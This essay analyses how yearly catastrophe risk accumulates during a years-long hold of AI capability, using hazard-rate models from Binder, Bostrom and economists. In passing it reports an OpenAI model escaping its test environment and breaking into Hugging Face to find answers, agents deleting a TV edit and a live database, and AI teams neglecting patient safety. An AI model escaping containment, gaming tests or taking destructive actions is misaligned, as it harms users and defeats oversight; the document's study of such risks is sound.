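# The accumulated risk of running AI systems just below dangerous capability for years

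## What a long hold is and how yearly risk adds up

Some plans for advanced AI would stop its general capability just short of a dangerous level and keep it there for years, so that safety research can catch up. Existing AI systems would keep running, and each year of running them adds some chance of an accident, a theft, misuse by an insider or harm from a flaw nobody has noticed. Over enough years, the accumulated risk can exceed the risk that the research removes.

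A hold deliberately stops general AI capability from rising past a chosen level. That level has to lie below the dangerous-capability threshold, above which a system could cause a catastrophe that existing safeguards would not prevent. During a hold, developers stop training generally more capable models, but almost everything else continues. Customers use the existing systems, companies run more copies of them, and safety research goes on, including experiments on those systems. Some employees keep their access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

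A hold limits how capable each AI system is, but not how many systems there are or how much people entrust to them, so their use can keep growing. In a July 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that even if AI progress stopped immediately, the next twenty years would bring a change on the scale of the internet, because people have hardly begun to explore what current models can do.

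### Plan A

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's nonprofit group, the AI Futures Project, published a detailed proposal for a hold. *AI 2040* presents the proposal, called Plan A, as a scenario that the group recommends rather than forecasts. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the premise is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

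The first of the scenario's two stops comes around 2030, when the two governments pause software progress (better algorithms and training methods) just before an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast capability growth from AI systems doing AI research. Computing hardware keeps accumulating, which matters a great deal if the deal later fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the scheme, adds that companies may still research new algorithms but must publish them, and that an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Capability therefore still rises after 2030, slowly and mostly through hardware, within a limit that both countries raise together.

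The second stop, in the mid-2030s, is the long hold itself. The governments stop all capability growth at what the group calls top-expert-dominating AI, which matches a top human expert in practically every profession but is not substantially better. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers would have reached that level in 2030 without the deal.

The scenario is unclear about how long the halt lasts. From the mid-2030s to superintelligence in 2040 is about five years. But Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's writing, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* of spending "the next ~10 years" at this level, which does not fit a 2040 end. The date is also deliberately flexible, since the governments may extend the pause indefinitely if alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, remains unsolved. Five years is a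 fair reading of the scenario, though its writers accept that the halt could last ten or more.

One reason to stop at that level rather than a lower one is the labour that AI systems could provide. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do it in a few years, provided they are honest and really are helping. His estimate depends heavily on that condition, and he also warns that a capable system might realise it is misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and hide it.

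The chosen level also depends on containment. Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that AIs at the level of top human experts are similar enough to present ones that current alignment techniques would more or less work, and that guarded data centres and constant monitoring could contain them if those techniques failed. He does not expect the same measures to contain a superintelligence. Planners therefore choose the highest level they think they can contain, because more capable systems do more research. This also means that more capable systems run for the length of the hold.

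Alexander gives four reasons against going too slowly. The agreement may fall apart, as arms-control treaties have. A government may have hidden a small share of its chips and could eventually use them for a secret project. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let small groups train dangerous systems. And nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help avert will continue to threaten people during the delay. None of these risks comes from the permitted systems themselves. He treats those systems as a problem for containment to solve, and does not count them as a risk that grows over time.

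The scenario has a great many AI systems running. Kokotajlo describes an artificial population that could double once or twice a year as factories produce chips and robots, until governments cap economic growth at about one doubling a year. Companies in several countries reach the same level of capability, so more organisations hold model weights worth stealing. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments carried out Plan A. That figure covers the whole plan, not just the hold.

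### Capability limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

Plan A is a scenario, but in November 2026 a leading AI company also began to argue for capability limits. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that Jakub Pachocki wanted such limits, with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A limit would set a floor that no laboratory's model may go below for the time being.

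A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people should loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer should pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

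Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the proposal amounted to no limits. That judgment is harsh but hard to refute, because the proposal contains no number. However, Constantin reports that OpenAI suspended both the training and the testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, and that the company says the pause hurt it competitively.

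Anthropic, a rival developer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its record of pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, and offered to work on shared measures. His main aim is to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. He doubts that a limit could rely on loss alone. Laboratories measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thinks loss is easy to game and expects that a limit on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

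This is a serious defect for a hold. If every laboratory froze its loss but continued reinforcement learning, capability would rise while the measured loss stayed the same, and the world could cross the dangerous-capability threshold during what people believed was a pause. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators to check such figures.

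A rule that forbids the next step until safeguards exist produces a hold whenever the safeguards are late, and nobody can say in advance how long the hold will last. Neither company has proposed to stay at one level for a fixed number of years.

### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk by how they relate to time. State risk builds up for as long as one stays in a given situation. For example, humanity faces about twice the risk from asteroids over two centuries without a defence as over one century. Step risk comes from moving from one situation to another. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord called this transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020).

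Moving from a held level to superintelligence is a transition in this sense. Only research done during the hold can lower the risk of that transition, so a civilisation that waited ten years and learned nothing would face the same risk as at the start.

State risk, by contrast, is a reason to favour speed, Bostrom observed, as long as the world after the transition is safer. Alexander's point about wars and pandemics is an example. The hazard argument applies the same reasoning to AI, since running capable systems below the threshold is itself a state that carries risk every year. Anyone planning a hold has to weigh the fall in transition risk against the state risk that builds up during the hold.

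### The arithmetic of yearly risk

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant h per year and each year is divided into n short intervals, the event has a chance of h/n of happening in each interval. The chance of getting through T years without it is (1 − h/n)^(nT), which approaches e^(−hT) as the intervals shrink. The chance that the event happens within T years is therefore 1 − e^(−hT).

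| Hazard rate per year | Chance within five years | Chance within ten years | Rate times ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 30% |
| 5% | 22% | 39% | 50% |
| 10% | 39% | 63% | 100% |

Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives a close enough estimate of the total risk when the risk is small. When the risk is large, this overstates the chance of a catastrophe, because the first one cannot happen in year eight if one already happened in year three.

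The rate need not stay constant. In general, the cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard rate over the whole period, and the probability is 1 − e^(−H). Suppose the rate starts at 1 percent a year and doubles every year because the number of running copies doubles. After five years H is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 percent, which gives a probability of 27 percent, compared with 5 percent at a steady 1 percent a year. Risk may well grow more slowly than the number of copies, since a thief, for example, needs to steal the weights only once, however many copies are running.

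Independent sources of risk combine simply. To come through safely, people have to escape every source, so the survival chances multiply, and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. The rates add. The numbers in this example are invented, purely to show the method:

| Route to catastrophe | Invented rate per year |
|---|---|
| Accident | 0.5% |
| Theft of model weights | 1% |
| Misuse by an insider | 0.5% |
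| Undetected misalignment | 2% |
| Total | 4% |

At 4 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent over five years and 33 percent over ten. Halving the accident rate would lower the ten-year figure only to 31 percent, while halving the misalignment rate would lower it to 26 percent. This calculation requires the risks to be independent. If a misaligned system persuades an employee to smuggle out its weights, that one chain of events fits under three headings, and an analyst who enters it under each will count it three times.

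Nobody knows the true yearly rates, and this uncertainty changes the accumulated risk. Suppose the yearly rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. The chance of catastrophe within ten years is about 10 percent at the lower rate and 63 percent at the higher one, which averages to about 36 percent. Using the average rate of 5.5 percent would give 42 percent instead. If the rate were known for certain, ten years without a catastrophe would not change the estimate of yearly risk. Here, they make the lower rate more likely, so the best estimate for the eleventh year falls from 5.5 percent to about 3.6 percent, although the systems are no safer than before.

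### Which events count

These sums should count only the risk of catastrophe, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control. A hold-ending event, such as a theft or the collapse of an agreement, isn't itself a catastrophe, so it counts only to the extent that it leads to one. The 1 percent for theft in the invented example is therefore the yearly chance of a catastrophe resulting from theft. It could reflect a 5 percent yearly chance of theft and a one in five chance that a theft leads to catastrophe.

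Most failures are recoverable incidents. In one that Kokotajlo discussed with 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI model facing a very hard hacking test used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment. It then broke into Hugging Face, a separate company, where it apparently expected to find the answers. Hugging Face noticed and told OpenAI. Such an incident is not a catastrophe, but it is evidence of how likely one is. If there were ten incidents a year, each with a one in a thousand chance of ending in catastrophe, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be about 1 percent.

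Events that end the hold also shorten the exposure. Let c be the yearly rate of catastrophe and b the yearly rate of hold-ending events. The chance that a catastrophe comes first, within T years, is c/(c + b) × (1 − e^(−(c + b)T)). With invented rates of 1 percent for c and 4 percent for b, the chance of a catastrophe during a ten-year hold is 8 percent, slightly less than the 10 percent in the first table. This isn't a real improvement, because there is also a 31 percent chance that the hold breaks down early and the world faces the transition with its research unfinished. If a quarter of those breakdowns led to catastrophe, they would add another 8 points. An orderly exit carries transition risk too, so the risk attributable to a breakdown is only the difference between a forced exit and a planned one.

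## When another year of waiting costs more safety than it buys

A planner who cares only about safety should end a hold at the point where another year would add more risk than it removes. Damon Binder published a short model in 2021 that locates this point. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes it as a minimalist model that trades accumulated background risk against the one-off risk of superintelligence. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan acknowledges using the same condition to value an extra month of pause.

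### The stopping condition

Let h be the hazard rate during the hold and r(T) the transition risk if the hold ends after T years. A good outcome requires the world to get through the hold, which has probability e^(−hT), and then to get through the transition, which has probability 1 − r(T). The chance of both is

P(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − r(T)).

Binder assumes that there are only two outcomes, lasting success or extinction, and that developers who try to build superintelligence always manage it. The aim is to make P as large as possible. Differentiating gives

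P′(T) = e^(−hT) × [−r′(T) − h(1 − r(T))],

so waiting helps only while −r′ is greater than h(1 − r). The left side is the speed at which research lowers the transition risk. The right side is the speed at which the hold uses up the chance of success. The hazard is multiplied by 1 − r because a catastrophe during the hold makes a difference only if the transition would have gone well. If the transition would fail half the time anyway, half of the catastrophes during the hold change nothing by this measure.

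Now suppose that research lowers the transition risk at a steady proportional rate k, so that r(T) = r₀e^(−kT), where r₀ is the risk at the start. Then −r′ equals kr, and the condition becomes kr > h(1 − r). Rearranged, waiting should stop when the transition risk has fallen to

r* = h/(h + k),

which takes (1/k) × ln(r₀/r*) years. Here k is the safety productivity written as a continuous rate. A k of 25 percent lowers the risk by 22 percent over a full year, because each month's fall starts from a lower level than the last.

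The starting risk does not appear in r*, so two planners who agree on h and k but disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be today should eventually accept the same risk. They will disagree only about how long it takes to reach it.

Binder's example assumes a background extinction risk, h, of 0.1 percent a year and a transition risk that falls by 10 percent a year, so r* = 0.001/0.101, or just under 1 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble. A government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war faces a higher h than humanity does, so it should accept a higher transition risk. If its h were 1 percent, it would go ahead at a transition risk of 9 percent. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, by lowering the risk enough for that government to launch while the risk is still far above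 the level that humanity should accept.

In Binder's model, h covers every danger that a successful superintelligence would remove, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Holding AI just below dangerous capability adds to h the yearly risk from the systems that keep running. h excludes dangers that would continue unchanged after the transition to superintelligence, since people face them no matter when it happens.

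The formula also rules out a permanent hold unless the planner can drive the yearly hazard h towards zero. If h never drops below some fixed positive number, P(T) shrinks towards zero as T grows, and any gamble with some chance of success eventually becomes better than waiting.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the transition risk starts at 30 percent and falls at a rate of 25 percent a year. The example shows how strongly the answer depends on h. Without any hold, the chance of success is 70 percent.

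| Hazard rate per year | Best wait | Success at best wait | Success after five years | Success after ten years | Wait that does no better than none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2 years | 89% | 87% | 88% | 36 years |
| 3% | 4.1 years | 79% | 79% | 72% | 11.3 years |
| 5% | 2.4 years | 74% | 71% | 59% | 5.6 years |
| 10% | 2 months | 70% | 55% | 36% | 5 months |

If a hold carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, holding for about eight years is clearly worthwhile. It cuts the transition risk from 30 percent to under 4 percent but adds an 8 percent chance of catastrophe during the wait, which accounts for most of the remaining risk.

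If the hazard of waiting is 5 percent a year, the first year lowers the transition risk from 30 to 23 percent and raises the overall chance of success from 70 to 73 percent. A third year slightly lowers the chance of success. After two safe years, the world has an 81.8 percent chance if it moves on at once and an 81.6 percent chance if it waits another year. Later years do more harm, because research has less transition risk left to remove while the hazard stays the same. A hold longer than about 5.6 years leaves a lower overall chance of success than no hold at all, and a ten-year hold reduces it to 59 percent.

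No wait helps if h is at least kr₀/(1 − r₀). This threshold comes from setting T to zero in the condition, and here it is 0.25 × 0.30/0.70, or about 10.7 percent a year.

The exact date matters much less than avoiding a serious mistake about h. If the hazard is 5 percent a year, any wait between one and four years gives about a 73 percent chance of success or slightly better. A planner who believes the hazard is 1 percent, and so waits 8.2 years, has only a 64 percent chance if the true hazard is 5 percent. A planner who waits 2.4 years when the true hazard is 1 percent has an 81 percent chance instead of 89. The two mistakes reduce the chance of success by similar amounts, but only the 8.2-year wait leaves the world worse off than if it had never paused.

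A higher starting risk justifies a longer wait. With h at 5 percent and k at 25 percent, waiting should stop once the transition risk falls to about 17 percent. Someone who puts the starting risk at 50 percent should wait 4.4 years, and someone who puts it at 15 percent should not wait at all. People may therefore disagree about a five-year hold even when they agree on how dangerous the hold is.

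### Very fast and very slow safety progress

Faster safety research justifies a longer wait only up to a point. The examples here use a hazard of 5 percent and a starting risk of 30 percent, and vary k, the rate at which research reduces the starting risk. If k is 10 percent a year, research is too slow to offset the hazard of waiting, and the best wait is zero. If k is 35 percent, the best wait is about 2.5 years, close to the longest that any k would justify. If k is 200 percent, research has removed most of the starting risk after 15 months, and there is little reason to wait longer.

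In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom found the same pattern in a model with a different downside to waiting. For a starting risk of 20 percent, immediate launch is best if research lowers the risk by 1 percent a year. The best delay is 8 months if research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, 2.6 years at 50 percent and 9.5 months at 99 percent. Long delays are best only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. For a starting risk of 80 percent and a reduction of 10 percent a year, the best delay is almost 14 years.

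Bostrom expects progress to be uneven. He divides the time before launch into two phases, the second of which begins when developers could deploy AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he does not define precisely). In Phase 1, researchers have only weaker systems to study. In Phase 2, they can test and alter AGI itself and use it to speed up their own work, so he expects a burst of progress that then fades. One of his schedules follows.

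| Part of Phase 2 | Length | Yearly fall in transition risk | Share of the starting risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| 2d | no end | 2% | falls slowly |

The last column follows from the other two. The first 1.3 years remove almost half the risk, while the next five remove only about another 12% of the original risk. Many of Bostrom's best pauses therefore end exactly when one part ends and the next begins, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. When k drops, the acceptable risk h/(h + k) jumps, so a wait that was worthwhile the day before may no longer be.

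With this schedule in Binder's formula and a starting risk of 30 percent, the best wait is 1.3 years for any hazard between about 1 and 5.3 percent a year. Under the steady model, the best wait at a 1 percent hazard was more than eight years. A five-year hold at that hazard would still do little damage, since the chance of success would be about 83 percent after either 1.3 or five years. At a 5 percent hazard, the chance of success would fall from 79 percent after 1.3 years to 68 percent after five.

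The burst in part 2a depends on researchers having the system they are about to deploy. During a hold below the dangerous-capability threshold, the system that will follow does not exist yet, so researchers would be studying its predecessor. Some of what they learned might not carry over, which could make the early gains smaller. But the large AI workforce that Plan A's supporters hope for could keep progress going for longer than in Bostrom's schedule.

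Bostrom also considers developers who don't know the transition risk and learn about it from tests. The true starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and developers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a further fifth. The best plan is now to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. On the schedule above, testing moves the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If progress in part 2c is 10 percent a year instead of 5, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk at launch slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Expected benefit rises in both cases. A hold with a date fixed by treaty would lose this advantage unless governments agreed to act on test results.

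### Counting ordinary deaths

Bostrom's delays are short mainly because he counts the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Binder's model leaves these deaths out. Bostrom assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching immediately lengthens the average life unless the chance that AI kills everyone is above 97 percent. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

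The mathematics resembles Binder's. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1 in 40 or 2.5 percent, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1 in 1,400. The transition risk at which existing people should stop waiting is

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

Ordinary mortality replaces h, and Bostrom subtracts m₁ because some people would still die after a successful launch. In the worked example, the best wait is 4.9 years if AI poses no hazard during the hold, and 3.7 years if there is a 1 percent yearly chance that AI kills everyone during the hold. With the same AI hazard, counting only the survival of humanity makes the best wait 8.2 years, as in the table above.

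If AI posed no risk during the hold and no other hazard existed, a planner concerned only with safety could wait forever without adding any risk. Bostrom's short delays therefore reflect what waiting would mean for people who will die of cancer or old age in the meantime, and are not evidence that a hold is dangerous. That loss is real, and a government may well care about it, but adding it to the hazard rate changes the question from whether humanity survives to how long people alive today will live.

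Bostrom openly leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may live in the future, to later work. He notes that his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can be best on that view if they lower existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still accuses him of taking up a position that he can disown when challenged, and objects that the paper does not discuss whether the world's population consents to the gamble. The complaint about consent is fair, but it concerns who may decide and does not change the arithmetic.

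Two other assumptions about value change the best launch date in Bostrom's model. Discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens the delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the best plan changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Neither assumption affects Binder's model, which counts only the chance of success.

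Bostrom comes closest to the hazard argument when he lets mortality change during the pause. AI systems just short of AGI might spread the ability to make bioweapons, lead to swarms of autonomous drones or raise the chance of a major war. They might also improve medicine, but clinical trials are slow, and he thinks a sudden change in mortality would more likely be for the worse. The table shows the pause lengths he finds best on the schedule above, with AGI available from the start.

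| Starting transition risk | Mortality unchanged | Mortality doubles to 1 in 20 | Mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5 years | 24.7 years |

For a person alive today, doubling the yearly chance of dying from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 has the same effect on life expectancy as adding a 2.5 percent yearly chance that AI kills everyone. Bostrom calls the effect of the doubling fairly modest, and in several rows it is, but at a starting risk of 80 percent it removes more than half of the pause. The last column shows how much of the reason to hurry came from ordinary deaths. With those nearly gone, the wait is limited mostly by the 3 percent discount rate and the better life that people expect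 afterwards. Halving the discount rate lengthens the 18-year pause to almost 34 years.

His list of ways a pause could go wrong also includes the hazard argument, but it is one of more than a dozen items, and he doesn't quantify it.

### When speed lowers total risk

Binder and Bostrom ask when to take a single dangerous step. Economists have asked whether faster technological development in general makes an eventual catastrophe more or less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that it usually makes one less likely.

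In their simplest model the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and technology passes through every level once. The risk from any stretch of development is the hazard at that stretch multiplied by the time spent there. Added up over all levels, the cumulative hazard is

∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and dA/dt is the speed of development. Doubling the speed through a dangerous stretch halves the risk from it. People living at the time may see the hazard rise, because worse technologies arrive sooner, but the whole journey is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that puts the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century again.

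Their result holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, quickly enough for the total hazard to stay finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary speed-up makes no difference. They give an economic reason to expect a fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Risk can then rise and later decline as technology advances, as pollution has done in some countries. This argument holds only if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough and governments respond sensibly.

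Everything that affects the hazard must also speed up together, and this is the condition most relevant to a hold. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology, A, multiplied by x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2) represents safety measures that improve regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2 and civilisation has about a 14 percent chance of surviving for ever. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero, because the safety measures did not speed up with the technology.

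A hold does the reverse, stopping A and letting x improve, so the general result in favour of speed does not apply to it without further argument. The time spent at a dangerous level still matters, however. Whether the hold is worthwhile again depends on how much x improves in that time, which is the comparison in Binder's condition.

Transition risk also weakens the case for speed. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk regardless of how many others are under way, running the experiments sooner does not change the total risk, but a permanent stop could lower it by preventing some of them. In a revision under the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high, though they allow for cases in which speed is harmful. In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, Web Smith quotes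 a passage on the case where the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning roughly that doubling the number of experiments per year more than doubles the yearly danger. In that case, faster growth raises transition risk.

Smith concludes that freezing progress mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe. That is true if the freeze is permanent and the hazard stays constant. A hold of a few years carries a limited risk, which may or may not be worth accepting for the research done in that time.

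### Growth as the reason not to wait

Other economists measure the prosperity lost to delay. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, explains a simplified version of the model, in which people can switch AI on for a chosen number of years. Each year it is on raises consumption by a proportion g but carries a risk δ of human extinction. Society should switch the AI off when a year of life has become worth g/δ times a year's consumption. With 30 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that is 30 times. Surveys in the United States put the ratio at about six today, and it rises as people get richer.

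The systems that keep running in a hold bring both growth and risk, and how long to run them depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. People should run the AI for decades if that value falls slowly, but should never switch it on if the value falls quickly and the risk is high.

Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year when the AI is off, which makes switching it on less attractive. In one case the best running time falls from 37 to 15 years. He then lets people delay the start to do safety research. A six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent reduces welfare in most of his cases, because it postpones the growth from AI. It raises welfare when extra consumption keeps its value fairly well and either people discount the future lightly or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. The gain is at most 3.27 percent of the value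 of the future, and the losses are around 0.4 percent.

When people can choose how long to pause, the best choice is sometimes a long pause. If research reduces the yearly risk of the AI at 10 percent a year, a five-year pause lowers that risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. Houlden's original table showed no pause as the best choice for many settings. In August 2025 he reported that his code had mistakenly been finding local rather than global optima, and the corrected version gives non-zero pauses in further cases. This error is easy to make because a short pause can lose more in growth than it gains in safety, while a much longer one gains more than it loses. A search that starts at zero and stops at the first peak misses the longer pause.

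In Houlden's model, no AI runs during a pause, so the pause reduces growth but carries no AI hazard of its own. Under a hold like the one in Plan A, the permitted systems continue to produce both wealth and risk. His best pause lengths therefore don't apply to such a hold.

### What the condition takes for granted

Binder's formula is simple because the hazard, h, is constant. If h rises, planners should compare the speed of research with the current hazard and end the wait earlier. If the hazard in the worked example starts at 1 percent a year and doubles every two years, the best wait falls from 8.2 to 3.6 years and the chance of success from 89 to 82 percent. The effect is this large because the added hazard comes in the later years, when there is the least left to gain from research. Records of accidents, thefts and undetected faults in other industries are the nearest available evidence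 on whether such rates rise or fall with time.

The formula also assumes research lowers only r. In Gan's model, the same stock of safety knowledge protects people from both the systems already running and the next ones. To the extent that this is true, h falls during the hold and a longer wait becomes worthwhile.

The value of k is no better known than that of h. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. In his main scenario, which he fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments, the hazard halves every 2.9 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. If the transition risk fell at that pace, k would be about 290 percent a year, more than ten times the figure in the worked example. With a hazard of 5 percent and a starting risk of 30 percent, the best hold would then last one year. Because the fit rests on judgments,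 it is better evidence of how widely reasonable guesses can differ than of what k is.

The remaining assumption is that progress is steady. It could fail through an early burst, as Bostrom describes, or because research achieves little for years and then solves a central problem. Suppose the hazard is 5 percent a year, and the transition risk stays at 30 percent for three years before a breakthrough in the fourth lowers it to 5 percent. The chance of success falls every year, from 70 percent at the start to 60 percent by the end of the third, then rises to 78 percent after the fourth. Binder notes that the stopping condition holds only locally for this reason. A government that applied it year by year would have stopped waiting at the start. But if the breakthrough never came, a government that kept waiting for it would lose about three more points each year.

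## Accidents, and what reactor and laboratory records show about yearly rates

An accident here means unintended serious harm that involves neither a thief nor an AI system with misaligned aims. Accidents add one term to the hazard rate of a hold. Nobody has measured that term for AI, but accident records for nuclear reactors and for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens go back decades.

### How accidents could happen during a hold

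During a hold, developers would still retrain existing models to fix faults or suit new customers. Retraining could raise a system's capability more than intended and carry it over the dangerous-capability threshold before anyone noticed. Crossing the threshold would not itself be a catastrophe, but the safeguards would have been built for a weaker system, so an ordinary mistake could become one. Developers do make mistakes in training. Google reported in October 2026 that it had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The chance of crossing the threshold this way grows with the number of training changes, and so with the years and the number of companies making them. Running more copies does not make the mistake more likely, but it spreads the effect, because a company usually updates every copy of its model.

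A faulty release or configuration can cause harm without any change in capability. In October 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that someone had given it access to the production server. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov's Russian-language article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026).

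Neither loss was close to a catastrophe, but the same error could do far more harm in a hospital or a power grid. The chance of such errors grows with every year and every organisation that installs agents, because each installation has its own permissions to get wrong. Extra copies of an agent also raise the chance when each has its own access to something valuable. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells data security, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That is too many for these accidents to be freak events, but a rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many agents were running, or for how long.

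Many agents could also fail together in a system that people depend on. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each have a 1 percent chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each day, and the chance that half of them fail at once is practically zero. If a shared flaw also stops every copy on one day in 10,000, the chance of a total failure is 3.6 percent a year. Because copies of one model share its flaws, adding copies gives less protection than adding independent backups would. More copies and more sites mainly increase the harm from a shared failure, and longer operation gives rare conditions more time to occur.

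### Teams of agents

Agents can also fail together because each leaves a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each arrangement about thirty times per model. In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

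With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for the two weaker models. Capability did not predict the gap in a second job, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that job, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Developers who test only single agents could therefore hold capability at a level that looks safe but misjudge how teams of those agents behave.

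Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a shared problem to others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and tested the whole less often. They also noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to act when they did. Averaged across models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

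This explanation is plausible but not settled. Another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. It had to quote evidence for every judgment, but it knew how each run had turned out. In the news job, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study also didn't include other companies' models.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably improve safety, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This made the teams roughly as safe as a single agent again on the sepsis job, and on the news job for every model except Opus 4.6. So this part of the accident rate could fall during a hold, with little extra work, if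 the people who run such teams adopt the remedy.

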